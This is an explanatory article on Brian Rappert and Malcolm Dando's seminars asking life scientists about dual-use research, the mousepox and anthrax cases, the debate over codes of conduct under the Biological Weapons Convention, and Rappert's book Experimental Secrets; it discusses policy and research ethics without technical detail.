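# Brian Rappert's seminars with life scientists on dual-use research, and his book "Experimental Secrets"

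## Dual-use research and the first calls for a code, 2001–2004

From 2004 the sociologist Brian Rappert and the biological-weapons scholar Malcolm Dando ran discussion seminars in university life-science departments. They asked researchers whether some experiments should not be done, or their results not published, because someone might use them to make a weapon. Rappert, at the University of Exeter, had written about "non-lethal" weapons and professional codes. Dando, in the Department of Peace Studies at the University of Bradford, had written about incapacitating agents and the failed negotiations to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons. An international effort to write codes of conduct for life scientists ran alongside the seminars, and Rappert recounted it in his book *Experimental Secrets* (2009).

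Both projects concerned dual-use research, which is work that scientists do for a benign purpose but whose results or techniques someone could also use to cause harm. Nearly all of biology fits that description. Rappert recounts in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) that a US advisory board therefore proposed a narrower category in 2007, "dual-use research of concern", for work whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

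The main law on the subject is the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Under Article I, states agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. Because legality depends on purpose, a laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine. Article IV requires each state, in line with its own constitution, to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. Britain did so through the Biological Weapons Act 1974. The treaty binds governments, however, and offers no guidance to a virologist deciding whether to publish a result.

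Biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release, while biosecurity means preventing deliberate misuse. In *Towards a Life Sciences Code*, Rappert (2004) followed the British Foreign Office in using "biosecurity" for measures that keep pathogens and toxins away from people who might misuse them. Locks and staff checks do not prevent the misuse of findings published in journals, and Rappert and Dando were mainly interested in findings.

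### Mousepox and the anthrax letters

Early in 2001, Australian scientists published an experiment on mousepox, a mouse virus related to smallpox. They were looking for an infectious contraceptive that would hold down mouse numbers. Introduced mice, rabbits and foxes had done great damage to Australia's native species. In *Cutting edge*, a newspaper column about the decision to go public, Seamark (2001) called biological control the only practical and affordable prospect against such pests. The modified virus turned out to kill mice, including those that were vaccinated or naturally resistant to mousepox. Readers of the paper worried that a similar change might make smallpox deadlier and resistant to the human vaccine.

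Before the researchers began, their institution's biosafety committee reviewed the risks to people and the environment, and the proposal went to a government committee for approval. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers had raised the possibility of a lethal virus but thought it unlikely because the mice were genetically resistant. When it considered publication, the Australian government gave much weight to the danger of withholding the results. As *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains, another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without suspecting what could follow.

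Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to US senators and media figures. *Dual-use decision making* reports that twenty-two people were infected, five of whom died. US officials said the sender was most likely a US-based microbiologist who had obtained the strain from a culture collection. This raised doubts about the trustworthiness of scientists as well as the security of their collections, according to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* in Issues in Science and Technology.

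Rappert (2007) shows in *The Dilemmas of Dual-use Research* that, until then, analysts who feared genetic engineering would help weapon-makers had mostly proposed controls on pathogens, better detectors and stronger public health services. Congress's first laws after the attacks took the same approach. But within weeks George Poste, a former head of research at the drug company SmithKline Beecham who chaired a Pentagon task force on bioterrorism, told *Nature* that biology must "lose its innocence". Poste wanted grant forms to ask about possible misuse, journals to vet articles, and scientists to do most of the policing themselves. The Department of Defense went further in early 2002, proposing that researchers it funded get permission before disclosing results. It withdrew the plan after scientists complained. Poste and others advised their fellow scientists to devise controls before politicians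 imposed harsher ones.

### The Fink committee

The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, gave the problem to a committee led by the biologist Gerald Fink. The committee's report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, came out in October 2003. The phrase "dual use dilemma" comes from this report, according to Imperiale and Casadevall's *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015).

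The committee found that no national or international body was responsible for weighing a proposed experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before the work began. It said that informed scientists should discuss seven classes of "experiments of concern" before they were carried out, or at least before they were published in full. These were experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, increase its virulence, increase its transmissibility, alter the range of species it infects, help it evade detection, or enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

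The committee proposed to extend an existing system to review projects before they began. American institutions with federal money for gene-splicing research already had to submit such work to a local biosafety committee, and about 400 of these committees were registered with the National Institutes of Health. Under the proposal, researchers would also state on the form whether they judged their project to fall into an area of concern. The local committee would pass difficult cases to a national panel and possibly to the director of the National Institutes of Health, who could refuse permission. For review before publication, the committee wanted no government regulation and relied on scientists and journals, whose editors had agreed a policy that February.

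There were several reasons for this preference for self-governance. Even the experiments most open to misuse might help to fight disease, so a ban could do harm. Weighing the risks against the benefits took expert knowledge and differed from case to case, so the National Academies committee doubted that a regulation could define acceptable research in advance. It also feared that a vague official category of "sensitive but unclassified" findings would frighten scientists away from biodefence. And it had a precedent in the Asilomar conference of 1975, after which biologists worked under guidelines for gene-splicing that, in the committee's view, had prevented accidents without slowing the science. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because Asilomar dealt with accidents, which threaten the researcher first. Researchers have much less reason to guard against misuse by a stranger, perhaps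 years later.

The scheme also depended on people noticing when their own work was of concern. The committee called awareness the "key initial filter", but acknowledged that it varied widely and that most life scientists had had little to do with biological weapons since the early 1970s. Its first recommendation was therefore education. The committee held that biologists have a moral duty to avoid contributing to biological warfare or bioterrorism, though nobody can guarantee that their knowledge will never be used for either. It wanted professional societies to add this duty to their codes of ethics.

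### Why a code?

By then governments and other organisations were calling for a code. In 2001 the United States had rejected a legally binding instrument to strengthen the BTWC. That November President George W. Bush proposed mainly national measures instead, including a universally recognised code of ethical conduct for bioscientists. The British Foreign Office backed codes in April 2002, and a United Nations working group on terrorism, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Royal Society did so later that year. In November 2002 the treaty's member states, who had failed to agree on anything stronger, put codes for scientists on the agenda for their 2005 meetings.

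A code appealed because it required neither inspectors nor a new treaty. Scientific bodies could also accept it as the lesser evil, and the American Society for Microbiology argued openly that a self-imposed code was better than a mandatory regime. Those calling for a code otherwise had little in common. The United Nations group hoped to keep weapons experts from helping terrorists and to restrict public access to their knowledge. The Foreign Office suggested a promise not to work towards hostile use. A House of Commons committee wanted British funders to deny grants to scientists who would not sign up, and warned of "ill-judged restrictions" from politicians if scientists did too little. Rappert's list of possible audiences for a code included politicians looking for evidence that scientists were acting and that they did not need to act themselves.

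Those calling for a code also disagreed about where the discussion belonged. In January 2003 the US National Academy of Sciences and a Washington think tank held a conference on national security and life-science research. Nobody on the programme mentioned the BTWC, and Rappert, who was in the audience, asked why in the final session.

The word "code" itself covered three different instruments, which Rappert's 2004 paper separated.

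| Kind of code | What it does | Main weakness | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | States ideals, such as a refusal to help make biological weapons | Too general to affect daily work | Policy makers in funding bodies and professional societies |
| Code of conduct | Guides scientists and prompts them to consider uses of their work they had ignored | No penalties; scientists may never read it | Life scientists |
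| Code of practice | Sets working rules within a system of professional or legal regulation | May only repeat existing law | Administrators, regulators, funders and practitioners |

The American Society for Microbiology's 1985 code of ethics had the first weakness. It obliged members to discourage any use of microbiology "contrary to the welfare of humankind" but left them to decide what that meant.

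### Rappert's doubts

Rappert had begun to question the idea a year earlier in *Coding Ethical Behaviour* (Rappert, 2003), which started from the purpose of a code. If the purpose is to stop weapons programmes, history is discouraging, because scientists worked in covert programmes in the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq out of patriotism, professionalism and a desire for profit. Honest scientists do not need a code without penalties, and terrorists will ignore it. Defenders of codes answer that a code can also raise awareness, give colleagues a standard for condemning misconduct, or lead people to see their own work differently. Rappert took this answer seriously, but it means judging a code by whether it changes how scientists think, and he found little evidence on whether codes do. Some studies of other professions suggested that members rarely consulted their codes or even knew of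 them.

A code must also specify whom it binds and to what. The philosopher Armin Grunwald had argued that engineers should have only a limited responsibility to see that people follow the rules and to point out where the rules fall short, leaving the rest to society. Rappert doubted that this division could work for biology. Security officials were reluctant to say which research was dangerous and looked to scientists to define it. Scientists claimed that role because of their expertise, but the same expertise led them to disagree. Society, to which Grunwald would leave the hard questions, had hardly any voice in the discussion. Most of the discussion also concerned universities and overlooked the large amount of research that companies do.

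Rappert's sharpest point was that a code telling scientists to consider the foreseeable consequences of their work assumes that they can foresee them. Experts disagreed about whether the mousepox result had been foreseeable. Some commentators held that the Australian researchers had found it by accident, while others reviewed the earlier literature and replied that anyone in the field should have expected it. Both views could be used to argue against controls. A review could not have caught a result that nobody could predict, and if every specialist could have predicted it, suppressing the paper would have kept nothing from a skilled weapon-maker. Restricting the basic immunology behind the experiment instead would have damaged medicine. Rappert noticed that defenders of such research treated the same experiment as both important enough to publish and too obvious to be worth restricting.

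This shows why a code could not work as a simple rule that scientists apply to their experiments. Review may still be useful, because a finding can be obvious to a dozen specialists and news to everyone else, and a reviewer does not need certainty to ask for caution.

A code also assumes agreement about what it forbids. Almost everyone condemned biological weapons in 2003, but in 1970 the president of the American Society for Microbiology had defended research on them, partly because it might produce weapons that incapacitate rather than kill. Rappert saw the same argument returning with the new interest in "non-lethal" agents. Defensive work was just as contentious. In September 2001 the *New York Times* had revealed secret American projects that included building and testing a copy of an old Soviet germ bomb with harmless contents. Officials called this threat assessment, but critics disputed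 the label. Rappert compared the case with the code of the Australian Society for Microbiology, which both sides could have quoted because it forbids members to work knowingly on biological warfare agents and also requires them to protect the community from microbiological hazards.

The 2004 briefing paper, written for the diplomats and officials who would discuss codes the following year, was more constructive. Since no single code could do everything, Rappert proposed a "matrix" of all three kinds. The code of practice would build on existing safety rules. For example, Graham Pearson, an arms-control specialist at Bradford, suggested that the routine hazard assessment for an experiment should also cover its legality under the weapons treaties. Rappert drafted a text for the code of conduct, in which he told scientists that their benign intentions were no reason to set the problem aside,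 asked them to learn how others might use their work, and called for open debate wherever they disagreed about its implications. He also warned them not to expect definite answers from the code.

Rappert thought the drafting of a code mattered most, because people who argue over what it should contain have to think about the subject. He quoted with approval the saying that "a code is nothing, coding is everything". He conceded that some would not accept endless discussion as proof that scientists were taking action, and that professions had often used codes to hold off stricter regulation. He left open, among other questions, whether scientists recognised the dual-use possibilities of their work at all.

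He and Dando already had some evidence on that. In 2002 and 2003 they had done 25 interviews with academic and commercial scientists and science-policy officials in Britain and the United States. They deposited the interviews as *Accountability and the Governance of Expertise* (Rappert and Dando 2004). The interviews focused on a test case, the possible hostile uses of research into a family of receptors in the nervous system, and widened from there to biological weapons in general. *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (Dando and Rappert 2005) reported that the British academics they interviewed had shown little awareness of dual-use issues.

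The evidence was thin. Dando and Rappert had chosen their interviewees deliberately rather than at random, only some of the 25 were British academics, and full transcripts exist for just eleven conversations. Still, the evidence matched the Fink committee's impression of American scientists, and it counted against any system that relies on researchers to report themselves. It also made a larger survey look unpromising, since they feared that scientists would misunderstand or dismiss a questionnaire on the subject.

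## What life scientists said in the seminars, 2004–2006

Dando and Rappert also worried that scientists would hear questions about weapons as an accusation. In explaining their design, they cited Chris Argyris, who had studied defensive reactions in organisations. Private interviews would have allowed more exchange than a questionnaire, but each scientist would still have talked only to an outsider. Dando and Rappert wanted biologists to discuss the subject with one another. The project's University of Exeter web page, *The Life Sciences, Biosecurity, and Dual Use Research*, puts this aim ahead of simply providing information.

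### Questioning the audience

Most of the universities Dando and Rappert visited held a weekly departmental seminar, where a visitor normally presents research and then takes questions. They asked for one of these slots and questioned the audience instead. They showed a slide, asked a question and tried to let the discussion run until everyone who wanted to speak had done so. Rappert, Chevrier and Dando explained in *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC* (2006) that departments already expected staff to attend these seminars, so people who thought biological weapons had nothing to do with them would be less likely to stay away. Dando and Rappert contacted 85 departments in 75 universities to ask for a slot. Social researchers call a moderated discussion like this a focus group and usually invite five to nine people, but these audiences averaged 25, and the largest reached about a hundred.

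The moderators could get through eight to ten slides in an hour. In the later seminars they began by describing the mousepox experiment and telling the audience that the result was unforeseen. They asked whether the Australians should have published it in the *Journal of Virology* and whether it belonged in *New Scientist*, a magazine with a wider readership. Next they said that similar results had appeared earlier, and asked how else such work could be published. They waited until then to ask whether the experiment should have gone ahead if someone had recognised the danger beforehand. Researchers had since gone on to similar experiments with rabbitpox and cowpox, and the moderators asked whether scientists should always try to anticipate such steps. The last topics were codes of conduct and a national oversight committee like the one the Fink committee had proposed.

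Dando and Rappert asked permission to record each session and promised to identify no person or institution. Nobody objected. The two men then analysed the transcripts independently.

### Changing the questions

Dando and Rappert's first set of questions failed to find the point at which biologists would start to worry. They began with the artificial synthesis of poliovirus, announced in 2002, which they expected few people to oppose. They then showed how fast the technique was improving, and used the effort to recreate the 1918 influenza virus as an extreme case. Audiences surprised Dando and Rappert by thinking the differences between these cases hardly mattered, since someone would eventually do any of these experiments and every specialist would then know about it.

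The moderators dropped the slides on influenza and the pace of synthesis and turned to the claim of inevitability. First they showed how much American spending on biodefence had grown, hoping someone would point out that governments choose which science to pay for. Nobody did, so they made the point themselves, comparing the limited funds for many tropical diseases with the new money for likely weapon agents. This tended to stop the conversation. They had more success when they asked what a speaker's claim was based on, waited until somebody raised a related matter such as research funding, and then brought up the difficulty with the claim.

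Participants often said that restricting a paper was useless because "the genie was out of the bottle". Asked why the knowledge was bound to spread, they mentioned the pressure on academics to publish, the internet, and researchers who change jobs and take their methods with them. But participants also defended publication by saying that a paper contains too little detail for a stranger to repeat the work. One said that anyone who wanted to copy a technique would usually have to contact the original laboratory. If so, publication alone does not give everyone the capability, and the laboratory can refuse to help. The two claims can both be true, since a paper may show that something is possible long before most readers could do it, but anyone who holds both has to say which kind of knowledge cannot be contained. When both claims came up in one seminar, the moderators encouraged the speakers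 to discuss them with each other, and when only one came up, the moderators raised the other themselves.

### The first round

The first round consisted of 25 seminars between October 2004 and May 2005, 24 in the United Kingdom and one in Germany. In July 2005, Rappert told the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that the total audience was about 600, according to the transcript of the board's *Inaugural Meeting* (2005). The published analysis covers two pilots and 15 other seminars, and Dando and Rappert reported that the rest were broadly consistent with it.

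Hardly any participants had heard of the mousepox experiment, the seminars' test case. The increasingly surprised moderators began asking audiences directly how many people knew of it, and concluded that it would be extremely unusual for more than 10 per cent to have heard of it. Participants almost never mentioned the BTWC, and those who did rarely understood it. Participants also rarely brought up the state weapons programmes of the twentieth century or the security reviews that leading journals had already introduced. Across 24 British seminars, Rappert and colleagues counted only 19 people who added any information about weapons history, arms control or current policy, three of whom got it wrong.

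No participant explained how advances in biology might help a weapon-maker, even to reject the idea. Some thought that terrorists would use cheaper and simpler methods. Others thought the danger lay in countries with less regulation than Britain. The participants were used to regulation themselves. Dando told the American board that British biologists knew the rules on animal experiments and biosafety well but had not come across the dual-use problem.

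Dando and Rappert described the balance of opinion using two "ideal types", the sociologist Max Weber's term for deliberately one-sided models used to make sense of a complicated reality. A "security conscious" scientist believes that biological weapons are a real problem, that the life sciences could add to it, and that research should be reviewed before it begins and before it is published, backed by national and international systems. A "classic open science" scientist sees little evidence that there is a threat or that research contributes to it, and thinks such reviews are undesirable and unworkable. Few participants had thought about the subject enough to hold either position consistently, but the arguments they used came overwhelmingly from the open-science side.

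Seven objections came up more than ten times each. Dando and Rappert thought some of them much stronger than others.

| Proposal | Objection | Dando and Rappert's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-project review | Someone will do the experiment anyway | Relatively easy to dismiss |
| Pre-publication review | The results will get out some other way | Weak, because scientists can guard against disclosure if necessary |
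| Pre-publication review | Scientists are under pressure to publish | Hard to dismiss, because a blocked paper could damage a career |
| National review system | Nobody can judge social consequences objectively | Hard to dismiss |
| National review system | It will hold back harmless research | Avoidable with care |
| National review system | People will evade it, at home or by moving abroad | Hard to dismiss |
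| National review system | British life sciences are already overregulated | Hard to dismiss, because scientists did feel this |

They dismissed inevitability too quickly. They were right that no field advances without money, but that does not show that one committee can stop an experiment that many laboratories have the means to do, and participants usually had such experiments in mind. A better reply is that "in the end" may be years away, and a delay could leave time to prepare a vaccine or a treatment. Also, the likelihood that someone else will do a thing does not make it right to do it. One participant conceded that such work was perhaps wrong, but still compared preventing it to "trying to stop the sun rising tomorrow morning".

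Participants vividly described the pressure to publish. In one seminar they agreed in chorus when a moderator suggested the rule was now "publicise or perish". In another, someone guessed that the mousepox researchers knew they probably should have held the result back, but had put in too much work not to publish. This pressure is an odd argument against review, because it might lead scientists to publish something they believe to be dangerous, which is at least as strong an argument against leaving the decision to the author.

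The Fink committee's review system was meant to catch honest work whose results someone else might misuse. Participants who objected that people could evade review often misunderstood this purpose. One said that only harmless people would submit their proposals, while the people to worry about could work in a garden shed. Terrorists who ignored the system would not defeat its purpose, but moving research to another country would, unless that country had a similar system. The moderators asked audiences to imagine the system in force in many countries, but they did so to avoid suspicion of American security policy and to keep the discussion on whether the system would be useful.

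The doubt about objective judgement was more serious. Participants pointed out that many applications are not obvious when a project is being planned, and that scientists could not agree on what to regulate. Dando and Rappert responded with a proposal from the University of Maryland. It would first use a detailed questionnaire to sort projects into potentially, moderately and extremely dangerous. Local reviewers would handle the potentially dangerous group, by far the largest, and national or international bodies would handle the others. Reviewers would weigh social harms against benefits only after this scientific assessment. Dando and Rappert admitted that the scheme depended on whether anyone could weigh these credibly for the most dangerous work, which the scientists had doubted.

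A few people favoured oversight. Some feared that published research could give terrorists a roadmap, and others thought it reasonable for someone to keep an overview of the purpose of such work. One speaker saw a national board mainly as public relations, but said this was "not such a bad thing" if it kept up public confidence in science.

### "We need to know"

Besides inevitability, the most common theme was the need to know. Participants said contentious experiments should go ahead because they reveal threats and help scientists prepare defences. Some added that the only way to prove an experiment can be done is to do it. One said the synthesis of poliovirus had at last shown people in government how easy such work was. Other scientists disagreed about that case. Rappert quotes a letter to *Science* in which Steven Block of Stanford University called the synthesis "little more than a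 stunt", because scientists had long understood that it was possible.

The moderators tested this theme by asking who "we" were. In almost every seminar, participants overwhelmingly supported publishing the mousepox result in a scientific journal. They disagreed sharply about taking it to *New Scientist*, as one of the Australian researchers had done to warn the public. Participants said that publicity might bring money and political action, and that silence might later look like a cover-up, but that publicity might frighten people, provoke political interference or give someone ideas for misusing the work.

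To explore a middle course, the moderators told a story they had heard but could not verify, about a team that had published similar findings without drawing attention to them and informed the authorities. Some participants thought this the best solution. Others replied that any good editor would spot the danger and put it in the headlines, although in the story no editor had done so. Participants also often assumed that governments were monitoring journals for dangerous findings and preparing countermeasures. The argument from the need to know depends heavily on that assumption, because if nobody is monitoring the journals, a paper warns only the people who happen to read it.

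The moderators also asked how much "we" needed to know, using the growth of American biodefence research as their example. Here participants were more willing to set limits. Some complained that this research was taking money from more important fields, and others said that nobody could investigate every possible threat. One called it "a terrible model" to spend billions of dollars on experiments that led towards weapons.

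### Outside Britain

In late 2005 Dando and Rappert began to take the seminars to other countries, partly to find out whether the answers were peculiar to Britain. They expected Dutch audiences to be friendlier to oversight, because the Netherlands has a tradition of making science policy by consensus. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences endorsed the project, but Dando and Rappert arranged only four of the eight seminars they had planned, and suspected that the people they contacted did not think the subject relevant. Opinion on publishing the mousepox paper was mixed in two of the four. That was rare in Britain, where only three of 24 seminars had more than one member of staff speak early on for some limit on publishing. Rappert and colleagues acknowledged that four seminars are too few to establish a national difference.

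South African audiences were the most divided. Chandré Gould, who had studied the country's former biological weapons programme, organised seven seminars there in May 2006, with 249 participants. Two audiences were overwhelmingly receptive to the proposed controls and three were overwhelmingly critical. Any of these five would have been unusual in the other countries. Participants in five of the seven seminars also questioned the organisers' motives, which happened only twice in 24 British seminars and never in the Netherlands or Finland. The critical audiences tended to see bioterrorism as an American preoccupation that the visitors were there to promote. The moderators mentioned activities in other countries, but they never found a way to get participants to examine this claim, which often ended discussion, as the argument about inevitability had. The suspicion had some basis, since much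 of the policy on the slides was American.

In the United States they held twelve seminars in the first half of 2006, mostly arranged through personal contacts and hosted by major research universities and related organisations. Americans answered much as audiences elsewhere did, and many had the same misgivings about biodefence spending as the British. The seminar leaders had expected Americans to worry more about bioterrorism and to be readier to spend public money on countering it. Several people in each audience usually knew about the policy debate, and nearly all the host organisations received biodefence funds.

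Dando and Rappert had concluded from the first round that scientists needed education before anyone could develop useful codes. If ignorance explained the British answers, better-informed audiences should have answered differently. This comparison is a rough test, because the well-informed Americans were a minority in each room and their institutions' income from biodefence may have given them a reason to resist controls. Still, it suggests that many scientists would keep their objections after learning the facts.

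Two seminars in Finland, which the foreign ministry helped arrange, drew 40 and 17 people, including government officials. By late 2006, Rappert and colleagues put the total at 51 seminars and about 1,500 participants in six countries. The rounds they list add up to 50 or 51, depending on whether one counts the German seminar among the first 25.

### How far the evidence goes

Dando and Rappert wrote in their 2005 paper that they would be very surprised if a British seminar had a different outcome, but one of the last seminars in the first round did. A professor who had already organised a seminar for staff asked for this one, which was attended mostly by first-year biology students. Most of those who spoke favoured limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and regulating the rest.

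The moderators found that many of their questions no longer had much point. They had spent months learning to challenge sceptical specialists, and later admitted they had not realised how much this had shaped the seminar. Scientific training may teach people to distrust controls, or students may find controls easier to accept because they have no grants or careers to lose. A single seminar cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that not everyone interested in biology shares the objections common among working scientists.

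The counts of arguments are weaker evidence than they look. An argument that came up 11 times in 15 seminars was raised less than once per seminar, in audiences that averaged 25 people. In some sessions many people said nothing, and junior researchers may not have wanted to contradict senior colleagues. In print, Dando and Rappert were careful to say that they could not report any individual's views on the whole set of questions, and they counted arguments instead of people. Rappert was less careful before the American board, where he said that most of the people they had spoken to were "overwhelmingly" in the open-science category.

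Some of the conclusions also rest on what participants did not mention. The moderators never asked directly whether biological weapons were a serious threat. An audience that spends an hour discussing whether to publish a paper about mice may believe in the threat but have no reason to bring it up.

Participants knew so little about the policy debate that they rarely challenged the facts and quotations on the moderators' slides, even in the United States. Rappert and colleagues acknowledged that this made the moderators' information highly important in setting the terms of discussion. For example, the slide on publication presented the mousepox result as unforeseen, which experts disputed. The moderators also worried whether to correct participants' mistakes, since frequent corrections would have turned the discussion into a lecture.

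Rappert and colleagues defended the format by arguing that university departments make decisions in a similar way, with some people talking and others staying quiet. They had deliberately changed the questions to bring out people's reasons rather than collect answers to a fixed list. Responses were also similar across many audiences, which supports their account, but the same two men moderated the seminars and could have influenced each audience in the same way.

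The best-supported finding is that few participants knew of the mousepox experiment. It came from a direct question to whole audiences, so it did not depend on who chose to speak. Departments that agreed to host a seminar on biosecurity were also probably more interested in the subject than others, which would have raised the share who knew of the experiment.

Nobody tested participants' knowledge or opinions before and after the seminars, so it is hard to say whether anyone's mind was changed. Participants had praised the discussions, and Rappert and colleagues called the seminars an effective way of raising awareness. They conceded that the method was inefficient, since reaching each audience took a great deal of time and travel. Rappert had told the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that many scientists were still very dismissive of the concerns after a seminar had made them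 aware of the issue.

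## The negotiations on codes and the book Experimental Secrets, 2005–2009

The BTWC's member states discussed codes in Geneva in 2005, at two meetings under the British ambassador John Freeman. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 82 states sent experts in June, and 23 scientific, professional and industry bodies joined the open sessions as guests. In December, 87 states met to agree a report on the "content, promulgation, and adoption" of codes for scientists.

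Neither meeting could produce a code, because the mandate allowed states to discuss the subject but not to negotiate. The United States had insisted on the topic after President Bush called for a universally recognised code, but by 2005 American officials argued that a universal code was not feasible, as Rappert (2011) recounts in *Pacing Science and Technology with Codes of Conduct*.

Dando and Rappert wrote up the first seminars for the delegates and advised governments to educate scientists first. Scientists who have never heard of the BTWC have little use for a code that tells them to respect it, and they can hardly help to write such a code. Rappert and colleagues repeated the advice to the treaty's review conference in 2006 and asked it to devote a later meeting to education. The conference put education, oversight and codes together on the agenda for 2008. Many scientific bodies were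 asking for education by then, so the seminars may not have been the reason.

### What governments agreed

In the December report, states recognised that voluntary codes could support the treaty alongside national laws, while governments remained mainly responsible for carrying it out. They said codes should not impede scientific discovery or unduly constrain research and peaceful cooperation. Codes should cover managers and technicians as well as scientists, and give them a clear understanding of the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their work.

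Freeman had proposed more than the delegates accepted. The Arms Control Association's *States Agree to Pursue Bio Codes of Conduct* describes how they cut detail from the draft and removed a passage encouraging states to put codes into practice. Many delegates, especially those from developing countries, wanted a consensus document to contain only general principles. China's chief delegate said that each country should develop its own codes because countries differed in their scientific development and systems of management. Germany's ambassador wanted a firmer measure and proposed a licence for people working in genetic engineering or with dangerous microbes, which they would get only after training in the treaty and in risk assessment.

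The detail went into an annex, Freeman's *Synthesis of Considerations, Lessons, Perspectives, Recommendations, Conclusions and Proposals* (2005), which had no official status. Freeman compiled it from suggestions that delegations and guests made in June. The suggestions included a duty to report abuse, protection for those who did so, and sanctions for breaking a code. Codes might also name kinds of work with a high potential for misuse, such as increasing a microbe's virulence or altering the immune response to it, and give criteria for deciding when a risk was unacceptable. But the annex contained no such criteria, and it included advice against trying to define forbidden experiments.

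The mousepox researchers would have learned from the annex that their work needed particular care, but not whether to do the experiment or where to publish it. The states had also adopted the test of foreseeable consequences without settling Rappert's earlier question of how scientists could apply it when specialists disagreed about what was foreseeable. No one had to write, fund or enforce a code.

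### Codes for others to write

Scientific organisations did little to fill these gaps. The United Nations had asked the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology, which trains scientists from developing countries, to take up a proposal for a code from the UN's own terrorism group. The centre sought a joint text with the InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies, but the panel could not get all its members to adopt one. In December 2005 the panel instead published five principles for academies to use in their own codes, and 68 academies endorsed them. The centre offered "building blocks" for codes written by others. Neither text contained the restrictions on access to knowledge that the United Nations group had wanted.

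Rappert called this pattern "deferral". Of the panel's nearly 100 academies, he knew of only one that had followed with a code, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2007. Even that was a set of provisions for Dutch research organisations and companies to use in their own codes, and he could not tell whether any had. In 2006 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity also published "considerations" for a code rather than a code. Most of the instructions in them restated tasks that the board's other working groups had yet to advise on. For example, the board told researchers to assess the dual-use potential of their work while another of its groups was still working out how.

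Some societies adopted codes, but most were short and added little to existing law. The International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology told its members not to engage "knowingly" in research intended to produce agents of biological warfare. The American Medical Association wrote more detailed guidelines but seemed to give little priority to enforcing them. In Britain, a House of Commons committee had wanted a code tied to professional membership, but nobody introduced one. Scientists rarely need to belong to a society to do research, so expulsion would not have stopped anyone from working. The "ill-judged restrictions" that the committee had threatened did not follow either.

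### A book about code-making

Rappert's *Experimental Secrets* recounts five years of these efforts. He took part in open and closed meetings, advised on codes and often found that others expected him to promote them. He later said that this repeated experience was a main inspiration for the book, which examines his own part in the events rather than reporting on the seminars.

The book has five parts: "What code?", "Conversational Troubles", "Come and See", "Commitments" and "Endings". After a prologue, it has 45 short chapters of eleven alternating types. These include dialogues, reflections, "performances" and chapters called "On the Wire", "Composing the Field" and "Analysis of Analysis". Four chapters are headed "Concealing and Revealing", and another four form a guide to "Keeping a Conversation Going". According to the publisher, the mixture of styles and points of view is meant to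 convey the tensions and frustrations of diplomacy.

Rappert explained his method in two 2010 papers. In *Revealing and Concealing Secrets in Research*, he distinguished between what researchers cannot tell because they do not know it and what they should not repeat. In *Making Silence Matter*, which is largely an analysis of the book, he argued that writers usually treat both kinds of gap as regrettable and hide them in a footnote, whereas he wanted readers to notice them.

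Many of the meetings took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it or who else was present. Rappert found the rule much less clear than people assumed, because it does not specify what counts as revealing an identity. Calling a speaker "an American" is presumably allowed, but a further detail might give the person away. On a strict reading, authors may not identify themselves as participants, so they could never report anything they had heard directly. Rappert wrote that someone who attended ten events under the rule would probably hear ten versions of it. In conversation, participants repeated remarks and named the speakers, but he could not recall any publication on arms control that attributed a statement to such a meeting.

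In response, Rappert proposed that authors write a full account and then black out what they must not publish, so that readers can see where something is missing. When the rules made a meeting impossible to describe, an author could give only an opinion of its importance, or recount what came before and after it and leave an obvious gap. Rappert also varied how clearly he identified himself, since he was the only participant whose identity he felt free to experiment with.

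In one example, Rappert recounts a joke from an international meeting on science and new weapons. Someone asks how you get rid of the threat of bioterrorism, another person doesn't know, and the answer is "Stop talking about it." Somebody then objects that this would put a certain person out of a job, whose name Rappert has crossed out. The reader cannot tell whether Rappert told the joke, supplied the punchline, listened or was its target. If he was the target, he was admitting that his own work depended on the threat he discussed, but if he told the joke, he was making fun of someone else's work. Crossing out the name protects that person and makes readers guess at Rappert's interests, as the people at these meetings had to guess at one another's.

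The chapters called "On the Circuit" use overheard remarks without naming the speakers. Because others at a meeting might still recognise them, Rappert suggested mixing remarks from different events. In his sample, someone asks where another person got the idea that "we" had repeated the mousepox modification in monkeypox, a virus that infects people. The other replies that a man in a position to know had said so. He cannot give the man's name, but remembers the moment clearly because the man "was reaching for a croissant". This detail makes the story more vivid but is not evidence that the experiment took place.

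### Can a reader trust it?

Rappert's main argument for writing this way is that a smooth narrative would misrepresent what he knew. He was still trying to work out where the discussions were going and what other participants intended, often from guarded remarks and gossip. Secrecy also affected people's standing. At one meeting an official dismissed an academic's presentation by saying that on intelligence matters "there are those that know and those that speculate". An author who reveals secrets claims the same superiority over readers, and Rappert hoped that visible gaps would make them question it. He also worried that ordinary anonymity can strengthen weak claims, because nobody can challenge a generalisation about an unnamed institution.

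But his method makes checking even harder. In another of the mixed remarks, a speaker claims that no state in the closed sessions expressed fear of science "being shut down", and asks whether the listener noticed that "it" was not in the final report. A reader who knows about the 2005 negotiations may connect this with Geneva, but the December report did warn against impeding science, so the speaker may have meant another meeting or another omission, or may have been wrong. An ordinary anonymised account would at least have given the date and place.

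Rappert expected readers to make such connections and warned that they would have "dubious validity". He acknowledged that deliberate gaps raise concerns about manipulation and selectivity, but said that any partial account has the same problem and that his own paper was open to the charge. He did not claim to have solved it. One of his suggestions was to tell the story first and then produce official documents obtained under freedom of information laws, so that readers can reconsider what they believed. This allows some checking, although the documents often arrive with passages blacked out.

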